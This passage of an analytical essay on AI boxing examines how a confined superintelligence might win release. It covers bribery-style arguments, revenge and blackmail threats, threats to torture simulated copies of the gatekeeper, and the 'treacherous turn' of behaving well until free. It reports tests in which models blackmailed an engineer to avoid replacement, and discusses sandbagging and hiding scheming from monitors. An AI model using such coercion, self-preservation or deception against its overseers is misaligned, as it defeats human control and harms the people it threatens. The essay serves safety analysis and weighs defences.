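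Now suppose he is only 50% sure. The expected loss rises to four billion lives and the expected gain falls to 42,500 a day, so it would take more than 250 years for the gain from release to exceed the loss. Both calculations use the same death toll and differ only in how far he trusts the AI. The AI's argument gives him no reason to choose 99% over 50%, since a hostile AI would argue the same way. *AI-Box Experiment* gives the gatekeeper's usual reply, that he cannot know whether the AI is friendly and that releasing it would be too risky.

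The sum also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if the AI killed everyone. Anyone who counts their lives will want to be much more than 99% sure.

The gatekeeper can also wait and find out more before deciding whether to release the AI. Suppose he is 99% sure he can trust it. If the AI is telling the truth, a month's delay means about two and a half million deaths that releasing it would have prevented. The delay is still justified if that month's tests reduce the chance of catastrophe by as little as 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%, which even a modest test could do.

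The AI does have a fair answer to this. If the project has no tests to run, the AI can ask what anybody will know in a month that they don't know today. Waiting saves lives only if somebody uses the time to learn whether the AI is safe. A project that puts off that question can't justify the delay to people who are dying.

### A worse AI is coming

In the remaining appeal, the AI says that someone else is about to release a dangerous system and that only another superintelligence can stop it. The racing developers Miller described could reach a similar conclusion on their own, but here the AI supplies both the facts and the reasoning.

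Suppose the gatekeeper believes there is a 10% chance that a rival AI will cause a catastrophe, and that his own AI, if benevolent, would prevent nine out of ten such catastrophes. If there is a 5% chance that his AI is hostile, releasing it leaves a total risk of about 6%, which is lower than the 10% he faces by doing nothing. If the chance of hostility is 10%, the total risk is about 11%, and he should keep it confined. The break-even point is about a 9% chance of hostility.

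So he now needs to be only about 91% sure that his AI is safe, rather than almost certain. But, as in Miller's race, the answer depends on his own estimates, and the AI has a stake in all of them.

He may be able to check the claim about the rival by asking people outside. If it holds up, he can warn the other developers or a government, and he can ask his own AI to explain a defence that people could carry out. The AI may reply that no human defence would be fast enough. That could be true of a fight between superintelligences, but he would find it very hard to judge.

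If the rival AI is also still boxed, it can use the same argument just as well, telling its own gatekeeper that this AI is the worse one that is coming. If the argument convinces both gatekeepers, they will release both AIs, including whichever one they were right to fear.

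## Could it threaten or blackmail the gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper who ignores bribes and pleas may still fear the AI. It can tell him that it is bound to escape one day and will then hurt him and his family if he has refused to help. It can also blackmail him by threatening to reveal a secret of his unless he opens the box.

The revenge threat appears in popular accounts of AI boxing without a clear author. Blackmail is easier to trace. Armstrong and O'Rourke included it in their list of tactics, citing the 2012 Oxford paper on oracles. They didn't explain what the AI would know about its gatekeeper or whom it would tell.

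Any chatbot can type either threat, but before giving in, a sensible gatekeeper will ask whether the AI could carry it out and would have any reason to.

### Why take revenge after escaping?

The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book shaped by the Cold War's nuclear stand-off. In his account, someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. A government that promises nuclear retaliation gains little by retaliating once its own cities are in ruins, and its enemy knows that. To be believed, it has to bind itself in advance and make sure the enemy knows. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, makes its threat to stand and fight believable because it can no longer retreat.

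A threat of revenge after an escape has the same weakness. By then the AI is already free, so it doesn't need to hurt the gatekeeper's children to get out. A kidnapper who kills a hostage frightens the next family into paying, but an AI that has taken over the world has no future gatekeepers to frighten. An AI that has escaped but still needs to intimidate people has more reason to take revenge, though probably less power to do it.

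A superintelligence might need so little effort to take revenge that a very slight reason would be enough. It might also rewrite its own goals so that it will want revenge later, which a kidnapper can't do. That would firmly commit it to its threat, but the gatekeeper would see only the AI's claim to have done this, and the AI could make the same claim without changing its goals.

Engineers might be able to check the claim by examining the program. In a discussion that began in February 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, one participant asked why anyone would check when he would be better off if the AI could not bind itself. Another answered that the AI might already have bound itself to punish people who refused to look. But the gatekeeper has only the AI's word that it has done so.

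Somebody else in the discussion compared the threat to a young Stalin offering not to torture a man's family later if the man supported his rise to power now. To accept, the man would have to believe both that Stalin would punish those who refused and that he would spare those who helped, but many of Stalin's early supporters did not survive him.

A gatekeeper who cares only about his family's safety can compare the risks. Suppose he thinks that if he refuses, there is a 5% chance that the AI will escape later, and that it would then certainly take revenge. He also thinks that if he releases it now, there is a 20% chance that it will harm everyone, including his family. Refusing is then four times safer. The threat can only work on him if he thinks a later escape is more likely than harm from a release, so the AI has to claim that its escape is inevitable. It also has to seem gentle towards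 people who obey it, and threatening his children makes that harder to believe.

Calling the escape inevitable can also backfire. If the gatekeeper believes the AI will get out unless somebody stops it, he has a good reason to switch it off at once. The AI would have to persuade him that even this wouldn't help, perhaps because, as one participant in the 2010 discussion suggested, another AI with the same goals would punish him on its behalf. But that other AI may never exist, and the gatekeeper would be relying on the word of an AI that wants something from him.

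### Always pressing reset

The discussion started with a puzzle about an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its gatekeeper, but Yudkowsky's answer applies to any threat. He said he would always press the reset button in such a situation, and would therefore never find himself in one. He reasoned that an AI that knew him well would foresee his response and have no reason to threaten him, so he wasn't relying on being quick enough to stop it from doing harm.

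This is a precommitment: he commits to an action in advance so that others must take it into account. Yudkowsky's general policy was to ignore all blackmail but accept trades that leave both sides better off. Another participant recalled a whiteboard note that the Singularity Institute did not negotiate with "counterfactual terrorists", people who would make a threat if they expected it to work.

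Schelling's problem is much milder for the gatekeeper than for the AI. Once the AI has threatened his children, he knows that it is hostile, so he will probably want to switch it off whether or not he promised to. His employers can make this easier by adopting the rule before they first run the AI, and by promising that nobody who reports a threat will get into trouble over whatever secret the AI has discovered.

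But the rule deters only an AI that believes the gatekeeper will follow it. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that he will give in, *V* what it gains from release, and *C* what it loses if he switches it off. A threat is worth making if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *V* is a hundred times *C*, this holds whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%, so the AI should threaten even a gatekeeper it believes is 98% certain to refuse.

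An AI that expects its operators to shut it down tomorrow anyway has almost nothing to lose, so *C* is close to zero and even a threat with little chance of working may be worth trying. The prospect of a reset deters only an AI that otherwise expects to keep running in the box. A project that wants to deter threats therefore has some reason to offer to keep a well-behaved AI running, or at least to avoid telling it in advance that it will be shut down.

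An AI that expects a firm refusal can still flatter or bribe the gatekeeper, so the policy protects him only from threats and blackmail. The policy seemed obviously rational to Yudkowsky, but he conceded that he couldn't prove it was. A proof would need unfinished parts of some new decision theories, in which an agent chooses partly based on how others will predict its choices.

### What if the blackmailer commits first?

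Other participants saw that an AI could adopt a policy of its own, which was to threaten everybody and carry out every threat, whatever its victims had resolved. If it then met a gatekeeper who always refused, both would suffer. One participant concluded that the advantage goes to whoever makes a commitment known first. By that reasoning, anyone who might want to blackmail somebody should immediately announce that no policy of refusal will deter them.

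Someone replied that the two commitments differ, because a person who never yields gives blackmailers a reason to leave him alone, while a blackmailer who insists on threatening such people gains nothing. This seems right if the victims really never yield, but if one in twenty does, the blackmailer may still gain by persisting.

Humans can commit first, because they can set their policy on threats before the boxed AI exists. But a person's resolve is easier to break than a commitment written in code. A gatekeeper may sincerely swear never to give in, then do so when a message names his daughter's school.

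A threat can also be hard to tell from an offer. One participant gave the stock example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Offering it a hundred paperclips when one could make a thousand can equally be described as threatening to withhold nine hundred. The same is true of a boxed AI that will hand over a cure only in exchange for release. This is a trade if the gatekeeper thinks of the AI as a stranger who owes him nothing, but it amounts to holding patients hostage if he thinks of the AI as an oracle whose job is to answer questions.

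Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested comparing a proposal with a baseline, which is what each side would do if it weren't trying to influence the other. By this test, a proposal would be a threat if declining it left the gatekeeper worse off than the baseline. His critic saw no reason to treat that imaginary situation as special, and Wei Dai admitted that he was relying mostly on intuition.

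The AI's motives may also matter. Suppose it is already hurting people and offers to stop in return for something. If it started hurting them to gain leverage, the gatekeeper should refuse, because agreeing would reward the blackmail. If it had other reasons, a gatekeeper whose policy is to accept mutually beneficial trades should consider the offer. But he would have to know why the AI started, and it has a strong incentive to claim that it had other reasons.

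Wei Dai also worried that a benevolent AI facing a hostile one would have more to lose because it cares about people, as if the hostile AI held a hundred hostages and the benevolent one held only one. A kind gatekeeper would have the same disadvantage. Yudkowsky's rule is meant to make the number of hostages irrelevant, but the kindest gatekeepers will find it hardest to keep.

### The engineer's affair

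For fifteen years after that discussion, nobody had much evidence about whether an AI would try blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic described a test of its model Claude Opus 4, in an account the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The testers gave the model emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Claude often tried to blackmail him by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

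Anthropic's researchers went on to test sixteen models for what they called "agentic misalignment", in which an AI working as an agent chooses to do harm to reach its goal or keep running. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, where the models controlled an email account. The researchers also tested how models acted when their goals conflicted with the company's changing direction. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an account of the study by the law firm DLA Piper, lists corporate espionage as well as blackmail among the harmful actions.

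*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, though that range probably describes only the models that blackmailed most often, not all sixteen. Models often disobeyed direct orders not to cause harm. They also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning than when they treated it as a test. That counts against the idea that they were only playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

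These rates come from a situation the researchers built to put the models under pressure. They supplied the secret, the means of using it and an approaching deadline, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often an AI in an ordinary office would blackmail its colleagues. Because the engineer was invented, the tests also couldn't show whether a real one would have given in to the threat, which matters most for a gatekeeper.

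The model in the Claude test had almost nothing to lose, since its operators were about to replace it. The models may have worked this out, but they had also learned from a great deal of human fiction, in which a guilty secret that turns up early in the story usually gets used later. The target of the blackmail would face the same threat under either explanation.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, got a very different result when it repeated a blackmail scenario and an espionage scenario from Anthropic's published material. It ran four models three times in each scenario under each of two styles of reasoning, only 48 runs in total. The models clearly refused the espionage. Some responses in the blackmail scenario hit a length limit before they were finished, but in every one of those the model was refusing the blackmail in its reasoning.

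That gives six blackmail runs for each model. A model that blackmailed 79% of the time would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding it in all six, so these models clearly behaved better on this scenario than the worst ones of 2025. But the replication can't rule out a lower rate, since a model that blackmailed 10% of the time would still have a more than even chance of six clean runs. The experimenters thought a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. A famous test is easy to train against, and a model may recognise it.

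Researchers still use blackmail as a test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving in training, an automatic grader counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak his secret unless he complies. Merely considering blackmail doesn't count, and neither does reporting the secret to someone else without setting a condition.

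A blackmailer has a hold over a victim only while the secret is still a secret. If the victim refuses, exposing him uses up the threat without opening the box. But sending one email takes little effort, and an AI facing replacement might hope that a scandal would delay the replacement. This makes a threat of exposure easier to believe than a threat of revenge by an AI that has yet to escape.

### What a sealed AI could know

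The models in these experiments were far from superintelligent. They needed a damaging fact and a way to pass it on, and the email account provided both. An office assistant with access to a company's messages may also have both.

A strictly boxed AI would have little ability to blackmail its gatekeeper. It knows only what its builders put into it and what the gatekeeper tells it, and if he is the only person who reads its words, it can't reveal his secrets to anyone else. It might bluff, since most people have something to hide, but the gatekeeper could expose the bluff by asking for details.

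Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles would be even less able to use threats, because both are meant to care only about the current round and so would have no motive to take revenge years later.

Most boxes would be less tightly sealed than that. A lonely gatekeeper may confide secrets over weeks of conversation, and the builders may have carelessly given the AI their staff records. Requiring two people to approve a release makes bribery harder, but the AI could threaten to reveal one person's secrets to the other, or to anyone who later reads the transcripts.

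## Could it threaten to simulate and torture copies of the gatekeeper?

A sealed AI can't reach the gatekeeper's family, but it controls what happens inside its own computer. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote the Oxford paper on oracles with Sandberg and Bostrom, posed a puzzle on LessWrong about an AI that threatens to simulate and torture copies of its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky said he would always press the reset button in the discussion that this puzzle started.

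Armstrong's gatekeeper, Dave, has talked to the AI through a crude text terminal and refused to release it. As he is about to leave, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself unless he lets it out, and to torture each one for what the copy will experience as a thousand years. Each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through everything he has experienced since, and the torture will begin only if the copy also refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

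The AI is putting two kinds of pressure on Dave. It asks him to care about the copies, as he might care about strangers held hostage, and it gives him a reason to fear for himself, since he will suffer for refusing if he is one of them. The threat may therefore work on a selfish gatekeeper who is afraid of being a copy, or on a kind one who is certain that he is the original but wants to spare the copies. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail people outside, or create such minds to leave outsiders unsure whether they were simulated themselves.

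### Copies as hostages

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI does to conscious beings simulated inside its own computation. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) uses it more broadly, for the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general. A box does nothing to prevent mind crime, because the victims are inside it. An AI might commit it without malice, by simulating people to learn how they behave and then deleting them.

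The copies could suffer only if consciousness depends on what a brain computes rather than on what it is made of, which philosophers dispute. If they could, a million copies tortured for a thousand years each would endure a billion years of torture in total, or about six and a half weeks for every person now alive. Dave would have good reason to pay a large sum of money to prevent that. But the AI is demanding its freedom, and if he agrees, he releases something that is willing to torture a million people to get its way.

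One participant in the 2010 discussion argued that if the copies matter morally, their wishes should count too. They have Dave's values, so if he would accept torture to save humanity, each of them would too, and the AI would be torturing a million volunteers. This argument helps only a gatekeeper who would volunteer, and few people can be confident that they would choose a thousand years of torture for the sake of strangers.

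A more practical reply is that the gatekeeper can switch off the computer running the copies. Suppose the AI runs them a million times faster than a human brain, the speed of Vinge's prisoner. Simulating a thousand subjective years would then take nearly nine hours. If Dave cuts the power after ten seconds, each copy will have suffered for almost four months, which is terrible but only about a three-thousandth of what the AI threatened.

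Cutting the power would also end the copies' lives. Another participant suggested saving a snapshot of the computer's memory first. Years later, when computing was cheaper, people could revive the copies and give them lives good enough to make up for what they had been through. The copies would be better off than if Dave let the AI out, because an escaped hostile AI could simulate them again on far more hardware.

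### Why Dr. Evil should surrender

The fear of being a copy has an older source in philosophy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagined Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has built a replica of the battlestation with a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

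Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thought he should surrender anyway, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but the duplicate has the same memories. Dr. Evil knows there are two such men and where each of them is, but he doesn't know which one he is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

Elga borrowed a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to make this doubt seem less exotic. A man locked in the boot of his car overnight knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he wouldn't remember one at two either, so he can't use his memory to tell the time.

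Elga also thought that if someone is sure that several people in his world are in states that feel exactly like his own, he should consider himself equally likely to be any of them. On this view, Dr. Evil should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate.

Elga defended this principle of indifference by describing researchers who duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argued that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still put heads at 10%. He combined this with two less controversial claims to conclude that if both men woke, each should think himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

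In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, a philosopher and two physicists, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), found the argument circular. Suppose a man wakes after the duplication and would be 90% sure he was Al if he knew that both men had woken. He then learns that only one of them has. Either the coin landed heads and he is Al, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, at 0.9 × 0.1. These probabilities are equal, so he should now put heads at 50%. He will stay at 10% only if he thought from the start that he was equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga was trying to prove.

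Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that one could accept the 10% claim as a premise if it was plausible in its own right. They didn't find it plausible. But they still thought it reasonable to divide one's credence equally without evidence either way, and they agreed that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, assuming he feared torture more than he enjoyed his plans.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objected to the principle itself, arguing that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. A coin toss is a risk because there is good reason to give it particular odds. There may be no such reason to give particular odds to being a duplicate, so a range of credences might be more appropriate. A gatekeeper who agreed could reject the AI's million-to-one odds, but he would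 still have good reason to worry if his credence that he was a duplicate ranged from nearly zero to nearly one.

### The odds when the AI may be lying

Dr. Evil can trust what he reads, while Dave has only the AI's word. But Armstrong also asked readers to consider an AI whose design guaranteed that it was trustworthy. Dave would then be in Dr. Evil's position, but with more duplicates. If there are *N* copies, his chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1) by the principle of indifference, which is one half for a single copy and 99.9999% for a million.

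Let *p* be the probability that the AI is telling the truth, which requires the copies to exist and to be conscious. Dave could multiply *p* by the chance that he is a copy if the AI is truthful, which gives *pN*/(*N* + 1). If *p* is one in a million and the AI claims a million copies, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a copy.

Some philosophers would weight each possibility by the number of people in it who might be Dave. If the AI is truthful, there are *N* + 1 such people, so the weight is *p*(*N* + 1). If it is lying, there is only one, so the weight is 1 − *p*. The weights total 1 + *pN*, and the copies account for *pN* of that, so his chance of being a copy is *pN*/(1 + *pN*). With the same numbers as before, that is about one half.

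The two methods give very different results as the AI claims more copies, even if Dave's trust in it stays at one in a million:

| Copies the AI claims | Chance of being a copy, unweighted | Chance of being a copy, weighted by observers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a million | 99.9999% |

Under both methods, if the AI is truthful, the odds are *N* to one that Dave is a copy. The methods differ on whether finding himself in this conversation is evidence that many people are having it. With weighting, it is, and his confidence that the AI is truthful rises from one in a million to about one half before he has checked anything. Without weighting, it isn't, because the real Dave would be having this conversation whether or not there were any copies.

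Elga's principle can't settle the matter, because it covers only people in the same possible world. He rejected as absurd a stronger principle that would give equal credence to all indistinguishable predicaments, even in different worlds. Under that principle, a reader would have to think she was as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living her actual life. Weighting by observers doesn't go that far, since it still considers how plausible each world was to begin with, but a large enough *N* can outweigh a very small *p*.

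This makes weighting by observers dangerous for anyone who deals with liars. One participant in the 2010 discussion asked what would happen if an ordinary person threatened to imagine your whole life up to this moment in realistic detail, and then to imagine torturing you unless you handed over $100. Most people would keep their money. Someone who weights by observers can refuse too, but only if his trust in the threat falls at least as fast as the claimed number of victims rises. Dave has good reason to let it fall, because his colleagues know how large a computer they built.

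### What the copies would cost to run

If simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a million copies suffering for a thousand years would need about 3 × 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its language model Grok 4, so the torture would take about 60,000 times as many. A data centre that performed 10²¹ operations a second could run the copies only at normal human speed, so it would need a thousand years to carry out the threat.

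Most published estimates for simulating a brain in detail are higher. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation* estimated that a model of individual neurons and their firing would need roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second, and one that also modelled each cell's electrical behaviour in detail would need 10²². Those figures would make the AI's task a thousand or ten million times larger.

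The AI needs much less computation to make Dave doubt where he is, because it has to run the copies only until they decide. At the lowest estimate, running a million copies for five minutes takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of what Grok 4's training required. If each mind takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, the total is a little over half of what the training required. The AI could also use fewer copies. If Dave were certain that even one existed, he would have to think it as likely as not that he was the copy.

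The AI had too little hardware to carry out the rest of its threat while boxed. One participant pointed out that it could promise to do so later, if it escaped by another route and had far more computing power. Dave could prevent that by deleting the AI.

A shortage of information would be harder for the AI to overcome. It has communicated with Dave only through a text terminal, and another participant compared recreating a person from a little small talk to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. If Dave typed forty words a minute for two hours, he would produce about 29,000 characters, or about 230,000 bits. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections between its cells, so each bit would have to determine the state of more than 400 million of them.

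That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because human brains have a lot in common and the AI could learn much of what they share from a library. A superintelligence might also infer more from Dave's typing than any psychologist could. But if he has never mentioned his childhood kitchen, it can't work out which cupboard held the biscuits. To make a perfect copy, it would probably need a detailed scan of his brain, which its builders would have no reason to provide.

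### Copies that only resemble him

Dave's memory of the kitchen doesn't prove that he is real, though it may reassure him because the AI could never have known about it. A simulated man would be just as reassured by his memory of an invented kitchen. Neither man can check his memories against those of the gatekeeper outside, because each believes he is that gatekeeper.

Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, a popular account of the threat, doesn't require perfect copies. The AI claims to have already created a trillion simulated beings, who are all now deciding whether to open what they think is its box. They remember lives of their own and don't suspect that their world is an illusion. The AI promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and endless torment to those who don't.

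The AI would need only a good general knowledge of people to invent believable strangers, but simulating them would take a lot of hardware. Even at the lowest estimate, simulating a trillion minds for five minutes would take about 600 times as much computing as training Grok 4. A threat of eternal torment is also not credible, because the AI's operators can switch it off.

This version also requires the gatekeeper to accept a stronger philosophical assumption. Elga's principle applies only to people whose states feel exactly alike, which excludes people with different childhoods. The threat should frighten the gatekeeper only if he thinks he might be any of the people talking to a boxed AI, even though his memories distinguish him from nearly all of them. That isn't foolish, since none of those memories shows that he is outside a simulation. But he then has to decide how similar somebody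 must be to him to count, and the puzzle provides no standard for deciding.

A participant in the 2010 discussion proposed a nastier variant, in which the simulated gatekeepers could even belong to another species. The AI says it will create them only if the real gatekeeper refuses, and will then torture them all, whatever they decide. A simulated gatekeeper can't save himself by saying yes, but his answer may still be evidence of whether he is simulated. If he says no, he is either the real gatekeeper or a simulation that exists only because the real one refused. Either way, there are millions of simulated gatekeepers, and he is almost certainly one of them. If he says yes, he could be the real one, in which case the AI won't create or torture any simulations.

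Decision theorists disagree about whether this threat should persuade the gatekeeper. An evidential decision theorist picks the act that would be the best news about the world, so releasing the AI looks attractive. A causal decision theorist considers only what an act brings about, and if the gatekeeper is already a simulation, agreeing to the release won't put him outside it.

Even the evidential argument depends on how the gatekeeper counts observers. Suppose he is sure the AI is truthful, thinks the real gatekeeper equally likely to say yes or no, and expects 1% of a million simulated gatekeepers to say yes. If he weights by observers, he should expect torture even after saying yes, because the 10,000 simulated gatekeepers who said yes outnumber the one real gatekeeper who might have. Without weighting, saying yes would make him about 99% sure that he was outside the simulation. Counting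 without weighting protected Dave from Armstrong's AI, but it leaves him exposed to this one.

### A door that opens nothing

Several participants thought the threat was self-defeating because the AI could torture only a simulated Dave, who couldn't let it out of the real box.

Both points are true, but the AI is relying on the original gatekeeper to free it. It wants him to give in because he can't tell whether he is the original or a copy. If the AI keeps its word, a copy's answer also determines whether that copy is tortured.

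The AI has little reason to carry out the threat. Once the original Dave has refused, it could use its hardware to plan another escape attempt instead of torturing copies who can't let it out. It also can't prove to him that the copies exist, so it could lie about them without making any. If it claims to have bound itself in advance to go through with the torture, Dave has only its word for that, as with a threat of revenge. All this should lower his estimate of *p*.

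Another objection is that there can't be any copies yet, because the AI says that it *will* make them if Dave refuses, and it is still waiting for his answer. Armstrong anticipated this by having each copy relive the previous five minutes, including the wait. But if the original always cuts the power as soon as he hears such a threat, the AI never gets the chance to make the copies, and anyone who hears the threat must be outside the simulation. To get round this, the AI would have to make the copies before it spoke, as it does in Vice's version. Yudkowsky conceded that it could have done so.

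One participant proposed a test. He would tell the AI to torture him immediately, for one minute, in some way that would be impossible if he were outside the simulation. If it succeeded, he would release it, and if it failed, he would delete it. But a failure wouldn't show that he was outside. The original would feel nothing after making this demand, so to keep its copies matching him, the AI must make sure they feel nothing either. It also has no reason to prove its power to a copy, since a copy can't release it.

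### What the threat reveals about the AI

A threat to torture copies of the gatekeeper, like a threat against Dave's family, is strong evidence that the AI is hostile. It might well torture people after its release too, when it would have much better hardware.

For a selfish gatekeeper, this may be enough to justify refusing. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is a copy. Since the torture would gain the AI nothing, he puts the chance that it will torture copies who refuse and spare those who agree at 10%. He puts the chance that it will do something equally bad to him if he is the original and frees it at 20%. Refusing then carries a 5% risk of torture, and releasing the AI carries a 10% risk of an equally bad outcome. If he were 99% sure that he was a copy, the risk would be nearly 10% for refusing and only 0.2% for releasing it, so he should give in.

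An unselfish gatekeeper can hold out even when he is much more likely to be a copy. If he is 99.9999% sure that he is one, there is still a one-in-a-million chance that he is the real gatekeeper, with eight billion people depending on him. If the freed AI would kill everyone, releasing it would cause an expected 8,000 deaths. He might reasonably risk torture to prevent that. Dr. Evil had no such reason to resist, because his surrender would save the Earth.

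Armstrong's trustworthy AI makes this harder, since Dave can't dismiss the copies as a bluff. One participant thought that if Dave also had very good reason to believe the AI was benevolent, its willingness to make such a threat might show that its freedom was extraordinarily important. But an AI that always tells the truth can still be cruel. Dave can also use its honesty by asking what it will do once it is free. If it refuses to answer, he has good reason to keep it boxed.

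The gatekeeper could also ask the AI whether he is a copy. An honest AI would have to avoid the question, because it must give the original and the copies the same reply, and either yes or no would be false for at least one of them.

### The brain race

Some people would answer the threat with simulations of their own. One participant suggested promising that once humanity had built its own superintelligence, it would use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate people in exactly Dave's situation. Everyone who refused to release the AI would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The boxed AI could run far fewer simulations on the hardware in its box, so if Dave believed that people would keep this promise, he should think that refusing was far more likely to lead to the party than to torture.

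Elga had already considered how such threats could escalate. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own, and arranging for them to be tortured if they ever surrendered. When the message came, he would have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains and so shouldn't surrender. But the Philosophy Defense Force could have made thousands of brains that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could have made millions that would be tortured if they did. Elga admitted he was uncomfortable with the thought of the Earth's fate depending on "this kind of brain race".

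Humans would have the advantage in such a race while the AI remained in its box, but only if they really meant to spend part of a galaxy on parties. The participant who proposed the scheme also saw that it wouldn't reassure people who think torture is far worse than bliss is good. They could expect the party and still be terrified by the small chance of a thousand years of torture.

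## Could it win the gatekeeper's trust or affection first?

An AI that could wait would do better to be useful and pleasant for months than to threaten the gatekeeper, because a threat shows him at once that the AI is hostile. It could then ask for its freedom or let him suggest releasing it. It might earn his trust with so many correct and helpful answers that releasing it came to seem safe. It might also win his affection, so that refusing it would hurt him.

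Trust and affection don't have to go together. People trust surgeons they dislike, and love brothers they would never lend money to. Guarding against each also takes different precautions. A project can keep gatekeepers from getting attached to the AI by replacing them every week, but each new gatekeeper can still read the AI's record of good answers and come to trust it.

### The treacherous turn

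The obvious way to find out whether an AI is safe is to keep it in the box and watch what it does. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the "empirical testing" objection to predictions of AI catastrophe. The testers would put the boxed AI through many realistic simulations and release it once they were satisfied that it posed no risk to human life.

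In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an unsafe AI could win its operators' trust by behaving well in the box, then reveal its real aims "when it no longer matters whether we find out". He called this the treacherous turn. An unsafe AI that understands its position behaves well because its operators will release it only if they think it is friendly. A safe AI would behave well too, so the gatekeeper can't tell from the AI's record which kind he has.

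Suppose the testers start out 80% sure that their AI is safe. They think there is a 15% chance that it is a patient deceiver that never fails a test, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe but careless, with a 10% chance of failing each test. If it passes ten tests, they should be about 83% sure that it is safe. If it passes a hundred, they should be about 84% sure, and a million more passes would leave them at about 84%, because they have already practically ruled out the careless AI and a patient deceiver would pass every test too.

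A patient deceiver is a worse problem than an oracle that occasionally slips in a harmful answer. Random spot checks might catch such an oracle, but a patient deceiver may give no bad answers until it has escaped.

Bostrom thought an AI might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose, so that its operators wouldn't worry about how capable it had become. It might even accept being shut down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. The operators could secretly watch its internal workings for signs of scheming, but Bostrom expected a clever enough AI to suspect this and disguise its thinking. Testers might still catch it if they happened to be looking during the "conception of deception", a brief period when the AI has just realised that it needs to deceive people and hasn't yet hidden the fact.

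### Is this just scepticism?

Danaher saw a parallel with a debate in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue against God's existence from suffering that appears to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little to judge whether such suffering really is pointless. In both debates, one side reasons from how things seem to how they are, and the other answers that a vastly superior mind might have reasons we can't see.

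Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Someone who really believed that any suffering might serve a hidden good would not know whether to help a badly injured child tied to a tree, though they obviously should. Danaher suspected that the treacherous turn has a similar problem. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be dangerous and waiting to act. He compared this to Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is hard to refute but sensibly ignored by everybody. On this argument, people should keep testing AI as cautiously as they always have and give less weight to scenarios that are merely possible.

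The comparison with the sun leaves out Bostrom's worry that an AI that wants to get out has a reason to reassure its testers. A treasurer's thirty years of honest accounts are good evidence of how he behaves when auditors visit every spring, but weaker evidence of how he would behave if they stopped coming. Watson could win a quiz, but nobody had any reason to think it understood that people were testing it or had plans for afterwards, so it is possible to trust its record and still doubt a superintelligence's.

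Danaher didn't claim to have refuted Bostrom, and he also set out an argument for the opposite conclusion. Perhaps these scenarios look absurd only because people can't imagine how a superintelligence would reason. In that case, Bostrom wasn't worried enough, and researchers should shut down every AI project and hope that no AI had already turned against people. Danaher also gave a reason to be more sceptical about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything people see is evidence about him, but testers see an AI only in the contrived surroundings of its box.

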